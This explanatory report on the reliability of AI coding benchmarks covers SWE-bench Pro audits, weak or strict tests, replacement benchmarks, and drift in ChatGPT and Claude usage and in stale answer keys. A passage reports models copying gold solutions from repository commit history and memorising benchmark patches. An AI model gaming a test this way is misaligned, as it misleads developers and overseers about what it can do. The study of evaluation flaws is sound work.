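SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale AI, the data company that also made GSM1k. Its tasks call for larger changes, averaging 107 lines of code across four files. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved only about 23% of them, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro. The center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* presents the new test as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

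Contamination also seemed less serious in SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI asked models the same kind of questions about it and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

In eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this test too, and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the total. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the total. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true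 share is higher if any of those are broken.

Some flaws were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Unfair tests can't be the whole problem, however, because the best score was too high. If no model could pass a broken task, the maximum score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a model can guess an unstated requirement. Others may come from tests that are too weak. But weak tests were the main flaw in only about 30 tasks (4.1% of the total) in the agents' review and about 69 (9.4%) in the engineers', too few to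 account for all the passes on broken tasks.

Models could also copy the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models did this. Anthropic had seen Claude gain an advantage in a similar way on its internal tests.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months after making it. Ganhotra objects that in both audits the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so other developers can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate their scores. He also points out that AI companies kept publishing scores they had reason to doubt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it warned of evidence of memorisation in a note beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for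 Claude Opus 4.7.

### What has replaced them?

No single test has taken over. OpenAI did not name a successor in July, and instead called for new tests written by experienced developers. The changes at Artificial Analysis show how quickly tests now come and go. Its index for coding agents averages three tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists what has filled the place of SWE-bench Pro:

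| From | Test | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | A subset of SWE-bench Pro | Not listed |
| June 2026 | DeepSWE | 113 |
| October 2026 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 100 |
| November 2026 | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 |

The first replacement, DeepSWE, changed the ranking. It comes from a startup called Datacurve and draws on 91 projects in five programming languages. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the test separated the leading models much more clearly than SWE-bench Pro had. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on the SWE-bench Pro subset but between 64 and 84 on other tests. With DeepSWE in the index, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

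Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition argues that earlier tests check whether code works but not whether it is good, and that they pass some bad patches and fail some good ones. In FrontierCode, a patch gets no credit if it fails any essential check. Otherwise it earns at least 70%, and less important checks decide the rest. A language model applies part of the grading guide. Agents have internet access, but an attempt scores zero if the agent looked up the original fix.

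The tasks are private, which makes contamination less likely but also prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI could audit both versions of SWE-bench because it had the tasks. Cognition also makes its own coding agent, so independent checks would be especially useful. Companies' internal tests are even harder to assess. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement included a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, but Ganhotra notes that it did not describe the test's contents or how anyone had checked it. Other projects keep adding new public tasks, so that models have less time to see them in training.

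### Tests that accept wrong patches

OpenAI's February audit looked at tasks that a model failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that were too lenient. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, all by the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-5 wrote the new tests in two stages. In the first stage, a program identified the code that each gold patch affected, and GPT-5 wrote tests for the parts that existing tests never ran. In the second, GPT-5 made versions of the gold patch that were meant to be subtly wrong but still passed every original test. Language models voted on whether each version was wrong, and GPT-5 then wrote tests to catch the wrong versions that still passed.

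The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. The top agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell to fifth place, while the second-place agent moved up to first. The top five had originally scored within 2.4 points of each other, so small changes in their scores could reorder them. Across all 30 agents, the rank correlation between the old and new order was 0.82.

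Stronger tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 sets that required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these before calculating the figures above. Without those 53 tasks, the average drop was 11.2 points. Some of the remaining tests are still debatable. In one task, the agent had to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches failed when the new tests tried other values, such as whole numbers. The gold patch converts every password to text, but the paper's summary of the task doesn't mention non-text passwords. OpenAI's auditors might therefore call the test too wide, although a maintainer might still consider it a bug that the patches don't handle such values.

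Most rejected patches had more basic problems, however. The team examined 100 of them and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. The earlier UTBoost project found weak tests in only 10 of the 500 tasks, compared with 251 in this study, which shows how much the count depends on how thoroughly testers search.

SWE-bench Pro's tests were no better. Yu and colleagues sampled 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had solved, and later reported in a conference presentation that their new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97 of them (64.7%) and that scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. This is far above the 9.4% in OpenAI's audit, but the two counts use different standards. Yu and colleagues counted a task if a single accepted patch failed their tests, while OpenAI's engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged and recorded weak tests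 as the main flaw.

Strict tests lower scores, while weak tests and contamination raise them, so the net error is unclear. The 82 flawed tasks from the February audit could in principle lower an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 16 points, about as much as the top agent lost under the stronger tests. But agents pass some of those 82 tasks, and many of their failed attempts were probably wrong anyway. The two errors affect different patches, so even if they cancelled out in the total score, many individual results would still be wrong.

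### How people ask for code changes

Even with perfect tests, benchmark tasks taken from GitHub issues would be worded differently from users' requests to coding agents. People write GitHub issues for other programmers, and often explain how to reproduce a bug and what should happen instead. Someone using a coding agent may just paste an error message and ask for a fix.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Pro with 718 human-written opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Of the real requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem or requested feature, sometimes with minor extras such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that sparse. Among bug reports, 5.4% of the real requests described the desired behaviour, compared with 73.5% of the benchmark tasks.

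The team then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests. They used a language model to sort the original sentences by the kind of information they gave, removed whatever real users tend to leave out, and put the rest in a casual style. The code and the tests stayed the same. All seven models did worse, by 6.4 points on average (the table gives the percentage of tasks solved):

| Model | Original task | Realistic request |
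|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second. Its lead over Qwen3.7 Plus on the realistic requests is half a point, too small to show that MiMo is better. But MiMo costs 6.5 cents per task compared with Qwen's 16.1, so a buyer who relied on the original ranking could have paid more than twice as much for no clear benefit.

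An earlier Microsoft paper, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also rewrote tasks in the style of real users. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several aspects of the text at once, making it hard to tell which mattered. They separated the effects in further runs with four models. Casual wording alone made no significant difference. For bug fixes, removing the steps to reproduce the bug and the user's system details had no consistent effect, but removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered scores by 8 points. Overall, scores fell more for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for new features (3.7 points), probably because a feature request already describes what the user wants.

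Part of this drop may come from the grading. The hidden tests still check for the behaviour in the original issue, even when the shortened request no longer mentions it. An agent that makes a sensible guess can fail, although a real user might have been happy with the result. A real user might also have answered a quick question, but the agents in this experiment could not ask any. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

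### What maintainers would merge

The other difference is what counts as finished work. On SWE-bench, a patch only has to pass the tests, but a maintainer also has to work with the code afterward. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

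Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 gold patches, human-written code that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

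About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, which supports Yu and colleagues' finding that the tests let faulty patches through. Because both studies' results include such patches, adding METR's gap to the drop Yu and colleagues found would count some patches twice.

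Maintainers' objections to final details cannot explain the whole gap. When METR lowered the standard to pass any patch that the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the agents' scores were still only about half of their automated scores. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool.

METR warns against reading this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. However, the study favored the agents by not penalizing missing tests, which the maintainers would normally expect a programmer to supply. The gold patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results are weak evidence about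 larger jobs.

METR found few signs of the overly strict tests that OpenAI reported. Maintainers working with METR reviewed some patches that had failed the automated tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 tasks. But METR did not choose these tasks at random, and OpenAI deliberately audited the tasks most likely to have overly strict tests.

### Which gaps grew with time?

Most of these problems existed when the test sets were new. The tests that are too strict or too weak came with the original pull requests and are grader error. The difference in how people word requests is initial mismatch, because SWE-bench always used issues written for human readers. The part of METR's gap that concerns code quality is also initial mismatch, because SWE-bench never graded quality. The part that concerns broken code is grader error.

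Exposure is the problem most likely to have grown. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated, which is plausible for a popular public test, but OpenAI questioned the three models only once and so did not measure the increase. The number of flawed tasks did not grow, but they mattered more as scores rose. When the best models solved 23% of SWE-bench Pro, they still had plenty of room to improve on sound tasks, but at 80% they had little or none.

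The gap METR found between automated scores and maintainers' acceptance rates may also have widened. The scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so METR considers the evidence weak.

None of these studies measured whether developers' requests or maintainers' standards had changed since the tests appeared. But about a third of the 1,589 opening requests that Kim and colleagues started with were plans that Claude Code had drafted, and they excluded these because no person had written them. Such plans are probably more detailed than what users type, so if they are becoming more common, the requests that agents receive may be moving closer to the style of the benchmark.

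## How fast does real use move away from a fixed test set?

Measuring input drift requires at least two measurements of live traffic, made by the same method. The studies of coding tests couldn't measure it because they compared benchmark tasks with real work at only one point in time. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such repeated measurements for their general assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, and ChatGPT's series is longer. If a test set had matched the topics of ChatGPT users' requests in July 2024, more than a fifth of its cases would have needed new topics to match them in September 2026. Some shares of Claude's usage moved by seven percentage points in three months, and some changes later reversed.

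### Two years of ChatGPT requests

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans but excludes business plans, users who gave their age as under 18, and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, assigned each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. No person read the messages. The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear by itself.

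OpenAI now updates these statistics under the name Signals. Version 3.0, from October 2026, classifies a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, using the same instructions throughout. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes enterprise use and the coding agent Codex (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026), so it probably underrepresents business and technical requests. The Signals figures below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), for which the trade journalist Luis Rijo went through all 24 data files. All figures are percentages of messages, and the last row is what remains after the other four.

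| Topic | July 2024 (2025 study) | Mid-2025 (2025 study) | July 2024 (Signals) | September 2026 (Signals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36 | 24 | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Practical guidance | 29 | 29 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Technical help | 12 | 5 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Images and other media | 2 | 7 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Everything else | 21 | 35 | 24.3 | 37.1 |

Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions. Technical help is programming, mathematics and data analysis. "Everything else" combines requests for information, self-expression (such as small talk and role play) and messages that fit no other topic. Most of this category's growth in the 2025 study came from requests for information, which rose from 14% to 24%.

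A single number can summarise the shift. Suppose that a team froze a test set whose topics matched live traffic at the first date. Let $p_k$ be the share of topic $k$ at that date and $q_k$ its share at the second. The smallest share of cases that would have to change topic is

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$$

The half is there because each replaced case counts twice in the sum, once in the topic that loses it and once in the topic that gains it. For the Signals data,

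$$D=\frac{12.7+2.0+8.9+6.8+12.8}{2}=21.6$$

In a set of 1,000 cases, the team would have to remove 127 writing cases and 89 technical ones, and add 68 cases with images or other media, 20 requests for practical guidance and 128 cases from the combined last row. The same calculation on the 2025 study gives a change of 19 points in one year.

Each of the two series can be used to compare its own dates, but they can't be joined to show whether most of the change came in the first year. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that version 3.0 took a larger monthly sample and restated earlier months. In the 2025 study, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. In the restated series, it rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Comparing the 73% with the 67.8% would suggest that work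 use had recovered since mid-2025, but the revision alone might explain the difference. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, similarly notes a smaller rise in requests for information than earlier data had shown.

### What the number leaves out

The 21.6 points are a minimum because $D$ does not count changes inside a category. If fiction replaced some emails, the share of writing would stay the same, and so would $D$. The last row of the table can also hide changes because it combines topics. If self-expression rose while messages that fit no topic fell, part of the change would cancel out.

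The measured drift also depends on how one categorizes the requests. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by whether the user was asking for information or advice, having ChatGPT do a task, or just expressing something. In July 2024, asking and doing were about equal, and expressing made up just under 8%. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had fallen to 34.6%, which makes $D$ about 11 points. The same traffic moved by 19 points in topic, 11 in intent and 20 in whether it concerned work, so a team has to choose the categories that matter for its own agent.

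A kind of request can also become more common while its share of total use falls. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total in the 2025 study, but their number rose from about 213 million a day to 716 million because total use grew almost sixfold. Old test cases about work would still represent a very large number of real requests, but they would have too much weight in an average meant to describe all users.

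### Shorter intervals and reversals on Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For most editions before June 2026, Anthropic sampled a week of conversations and used Claude to match them to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the figures up to November 2025, and the March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), adds those for February. The February sample had a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer product. The table shows percentages of Claude.ai conversations, with a dash where the two editions give no figure.

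| | Jan 2025 | Mar 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks together | 21 | – | 23 | 24 | 19 |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | – | 40 | – | 34 | 35 |
| Education tasks | 9 | – | – | 15 | – |
| User hands over a task with little back-and-forth | 27 | – | 39 | 32 | – |

The last row shows most clearly why extending a trend is risky. Between January and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users simply handed over a task rose by 12 percentage points. Three months later it had fallen by 7. Anthropic concluded that the long-term trend was probably still upward, but that the August figure had overstated its speed. A team that rebuilt its test set in August and allowed for further growth would have made the set less representative of real use.

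In another breakdown, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The remainder, mostly work, stayed at 46%, so $D$ is 7 points in three months. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students in some countries being on winter break during the February sample, so some of this change wasn't lasting.

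Use can vary more within a regular cycle than it drifts in a quarter. For the latest edition (June 2026), Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays but just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply.

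The online shop would see something similar with returns of Christmas presents. If its developers built their test set in early January and compared it with traffic in June, they would find too many returns in the set and might call the difference drift, but the set would fit again the next January. To separate seasonal changes from lasting drift, they could compare the same weeks in different years or use samples that cover a full year. The Signals figures for July 2024 and September 2026 come from different times of year, so school holidays may account for some of the difference.

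### Why requests change

New features give people new things to ask for. After ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities in spring 2025, the share of messages about images and other media rose sharply in April, then fell back but stayed above its earlier level. The rise was sudden enough that the new feature is a convincing explanation. The evidence that ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, had a similar effect is weaker. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share reached 7.8% after that release but had been rising steadily since the start of the year.

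Features can also move requests from one product to another. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have shrunk on ChatGPT because programmers had moved to coding agents and to the API, which lets other software use a model. Anthropic describes the same movement from Claude.ai to its own API, where its agent Claude Code accounts for a large share of traffic. Demand for coding help may well have grown during this time, but the chat product's test set would still have too many coding cases, and the coding agent's might have too few.

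New groups of users bring different requests. In the Signals data, the share of messages sent by adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026. The share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%, and the share from users aged 65 and older tripled to 2.7%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Sign-ups to Claude.ai increased around February 2026, and Anthropic describes the new users as more casual, with questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance.

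But requests also change when the users stay the same. Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by when they had signed up and found that the share of non-work messages rose within every group. The earliest users' share stayed very close to the overall share. The researchers therefore attribute the decline in the share of work messages mainly to existing users changing what they did, rather than to new users. A company with a stable list of customers can't assume that its test set will stay current.

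People also change how they phrase requests, and the product they use seems to influence this. In the June edition, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat products and with Cowork, its agent for office work. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt, though the underlying requests were similar. Across all kinds of output, Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. Claude Code sessions used the most capable models far more often, but a difference of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on the mid-range model Sonnet. Anthropic compared the products during one period, so these results don't measure change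 over time. But if people move from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, a test set made of 13-round conversations will no longer resemble the way they work, even if they still want the same articles.

### Do users hand over harder work as agents succeed?

An agent's success might change the requests it receives. Suppose the shop's agent reliably handles simple refunds. Customers who used to phone about complicated problems, such as one payment split across three orders and a gift card, may start bringing those to the agent too. Its live traffic would then become harder, while the test set still contained the simple refunds.

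Anthropic's March edition reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work than newer users. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost one year for each additional year since sign-up. Personal use made up 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among people who had joined a year before.

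Experienced users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 points, as judged by Claude. This might be because they chose tasks that Claude does well. The difference shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people within the same narrow kind of task, and was about 4 points after further adjustment for the model, the country and the type of use.

These results don't show that users hand over harder work after early successes, though they are consistent with it, because Anthropic compared different people on the same dates and did not follow the same people over time. Anthropic notes that early adopters may have been programmers with hard tasks from their first day, and that people who got poor results may have left, so that only satisfied people remained among the experienced users. The experienced users were also less likely to hand over a whole task in one go, which fits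 poorly with the idea that success leads people to delegate more.

OpenAI followed a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. However, the task count included every kind a person had ever tried, so it couldn't fall, and it didn't measure how difficult the tasks were. Stronger evidence would come from recording how hard each person's requests were before and after the agent first succeeded, and comparing these people with those for whom it had failed.

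The average request on Claude.ai became slightly easier between November 2025 and February 2026. The schooling needed to understand the prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would have needed to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. As a product grows, newcomers can make the average request easier even if each user brings harder ones over time.

The direction matters because agents do worse on harder work. The January edition reports that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. If customers hand over longer tasks, an agent can improve at every kind of task and still succeed less often overall.

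### Old models and old tests

A model can also become outdated, which is a different problem from a test becoming outdated. The model stays fixed while the questions become newer, and it may have little information about events after its training cutoff. GPT-4o mini's lower scores on questions about such events in *Test of Time* suggest this.

A drop in accuracy on recent events doesn't measure how fast a team's golden dataset is diverging from what its users ask, because the questions stay fixed while the team usually moves to newer models. The drop does show that a model can lack recent knowledge, which an old test set can miss. If a shop's test cases all concern products from 2024, they can't show that the model knows nothing about the phones launched this autumn. Switching to a newer model may fix that gap, but the test set will still contain no questions about the new phones, so the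 team needs to check the age of the model and the age of the test set separately.

### From company-wide figures to one product

Usage shares for all of ChatGPT or Claude are a poor guide to how fast one product's requests change, since even related products move in different directions. Computer and mathematical tasks fell to about a third of Claude.ai conversations by November 2025, but on Anthropic's API they rose from 44% to 46% between August and November. In September 2026, about three quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan were unrelated to work, compared with 57.6% on the Go plan. Images and other media made up 7.8% of messages worldwide in the spring of 2026, but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

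Narrower data can show changes that are not visible in the totals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, calculated from these data that requests for advice had risen from 5.5% to 9.0% of work use in the United States within a year. For an advice product sold to American offices, that is more relevant than the worldwide share of practical guidance, which rose by only 2 points in over two years. But the US figure still combines many thousands of different workplaces. The shop's requests might hardly change for a year and then change in a week when it starts to sell phones, so the developers would learn more by calculating the same shares from their own logs.

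Published comparisons can also be mistaken for trends. The main figure behind OpenAI's August 2026 article *From asking to doing* compares settings, although the title suggests a change over time. People were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to do a task at work as outside work. The 2025 study, which did compare dates, found that asking had grown faster than doing.

Language models assigned all of these categories. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against people's judgments on a public set of chatbot conversations and report that the two correlated highly. But the categories describe what a user intended, which neither the model nor the human judges could observe. If a classifier makes the same mistakes at both dates, the calculated shift can only be too small. For example, if it mislabels 10% of messages in each of two categories, a true shift of 20 points would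 appear as 16. If the classifier itself changes between the dates, it can produce a shift even when usage hasn't changed. OpenAI also adds random noise to the Signals figures to protect privacy, which makes small differences between small groups unreliable.

New products can also force a change of method. Anthropic changed how it collected and classified data for its June edition because long agent tasks had replaced much of the chat that earlier editions described. The change was reasonable, but it makes comparisons with earlier editions less certain for a period when use was changing quickly.

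A change in mix affects an agent's overall performance only if the agent handles some categories better than others. Chatterji and colleagues used a model to detect signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in the user's next message after a ChatGPT response. Self-expression had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. These ratios date from 2024 and 2025, and image generation may have improved since. But if the order still holds, a test set frozen in July 2024 would give the worst-rated topic, images and other media, less than a quarter of the weight it had in September 2026.

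## What happens when the answers or the environment go out of date?

Answer drift and environment drift can make a test set stale even if users keep asking the same things. An old answer key can make an up-to-date system score lower than an outdated one, so a stale test can hide progress as well as failure.

### Comparing stored answers with current facts

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five public tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023. They first looked for time-sensitive questions, which have a checkable answer that can change. They had a language model classify each question three times and used the majority label. On a sample of 150 questions, the model flagged every one that human experts considered time-sensitive, but it also flagged some others, so its overall accuracy was 90%.

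In July 2025, they used a program to search the web for the current answers. It checked Wikipedia first. If that didn't help, it split the question into smaller ones and ran up to 15 Google searches, stopping once a model rated the evidence sufficient. Another model then compared the stored answer, the current answer and the answers of eight language models.

For time-sensitive question $i$ out of $N$, let $y_i$ be the stored answer, $y_i^*$ the current one and $\hat y_i$ the model's. The three measures are

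$$\text{Dataset Drift Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i\neq y_i^*]$$

$$\text{Evaluation Misleading Rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i\neq y_i]$$

$$\text{Temporal Alignment Gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i^*]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=y_i]\big)$$

For example, one question in the SelfAware test asks for the world's most populous country. The stored answer is China, but the current answer is India, so the question adds to the drift score whatever a model replies. A model that answers "India" is right but loses the point, which raises its misleading rate and adds 1 to the sum in the gap. A model that answers "China" gets an undeserved point, which subtracts 1 from the sum. Answering "Brazil" affects neither measure. The gap therefore better shows how far off a score is overall, because the misleading rate leaves out undeserved points.

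### How many answers were outdated?

Jiang and colleagues report that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers. The last column below gives the range of misleading rates across the eight models.

| Test | Time-sensitive, % of all questions | Outdated, % of time-sensitive questions | Misleading rate, % of time-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2 | 37.1 | 9.2–19.9 |
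| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8 | 63.8 (doubtful) | 7.6–17.1 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2 | 24.2 (doubtful) | 9.5–24.1 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6 | 36.9 | 8.1–23.1 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2 | 28.3 | 10.5–22.5 |

The highest drift score (64%, for BoolQ) and the lowest (for Natural Questions) are probably mistakes. Both match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same tests to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. They also conflict with GPT-4o-mini's results. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. That includes 17.1% where the current answer was marked wrong because it differed from the answer key. In the other 60.7%, the current answer and the key agreed, so at most about 39% of the stored answers can be outdated. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched only the current fact in 24.1% of cases and only the key in another 11.0%,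 so at least 35% of the stored answers must be outdated. Errors in comparing answers could shift these limits a little, but not enough to explain the published scores. Without the 64% score, the paper's suggestion that older tests are more outdated also has little support.

These are shares of the time-sensitive questions only. As a peer reviewer pointed out, the share of a whole test is much smaller. It is 0.8% for TriviaQA, 3.2% for SelfAware and 7.2% for TruthfulQA, and at most about 5% for BoolQ if the limit above is right. Jiang and colleagues replied that the whole-test share understates the bias where it occurs. The overall TriviaQA score is barely affected, but the results on time-sensitive questions matter more to a team whose agent mostly answers questions about prices and policies.

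Some of the measured drift may come from errors in the retrieved or stored answers. About 10% of the retrieved answers failed a human check, and a wrong retrieved answer can make a correct stored one look outdated. The method also can't distinguish an answer that went out of date from one that was always wrong. For example, Jiang and colleagues mention a BoolQ question about whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The stored answer is yes, although viewers can now watch free with advertisements. But the accompanying passage describes a separate paid version without advertisements, so the stored answer may have been wrong from the start.

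### How an old answer key can reverse a ranking

On BoolQ's roughly 450 time-sensitive questions, the choice of answer key changes which model looks better (figures are percentages of those questions):

| Model | Matches stored answer | Matches current answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 63.8 |

Llama beats Qwen by 11 points when scored against the stored answers but loses to it by 6 when scored against current facts. Switching to current facts also widens GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama from 3 points to 20.

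In 28 of the 40 combinations of five tests and eight models, the model agreed more with current facts than with the stored answers. Larger versions of Qwen also agreed more with current facts than smaller ones did. An outdated answer key can therefore lower the scores of better models more. The effect on a whole test is modest, though. With current answers, GPT-4o-mini's score would rise by an amount ranging from 0.2 points on TriviaQA to 3.1 on TruthfulQA. Outdated answers thus lower its TruthfulQA score, while the inflation that Haimes and colleagues found on that test raises scores by up to 16 points.

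Old documents can also lead a model back to old answers. BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, but the figures above are for questions without it. With the passages included, GPT-4o-mini's Temporal Alignment Gap went from +4.4 points to −14.9. Answering from the passage is reasonable in a reading test, but if a team stores old help pages alongside old answers, the two will agree even though both may be wrong.

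### When the shop changes its policy

Suppose the online shop's golden dataset has 100 cases, eight of which concern customers who want to return something between day 15 and day 30. The shop then cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the eight answers. Version A of the agent has the old rule written into its instructions, while version B looks up the current policy each time. Each handles 80 of the other 92 cases correctly.

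Version A scores 88% and version B 80%, but a current answer key would reverse the scores. The developers see an 8-point regression and may reject version B, which gets the policy right, while version A keeps promising refunds that the shop no longer gives.

The shop could avoid this error by generating answers from its policy records. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with databases that record when each fact starts and stops being true. When someone updates a record, the matching answers update too. But this only works for facts that someone records, so the answers would not reflect an unrecorded change, such as managers starting to prefer that agents offer an exchange before a refund.

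### Tools that stop working

Environment drift can make an agent fail even when the correct answer stays the same. ToolBench, a test from 2023, asks language models to complete tasks with thousands of real online APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran several agents months after the release with the same models and settings. The pass rate of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, fell from 57% to 34%. The pass rate of GPT-3.5 with the same search method fell only from 54.5% to 53.2%.

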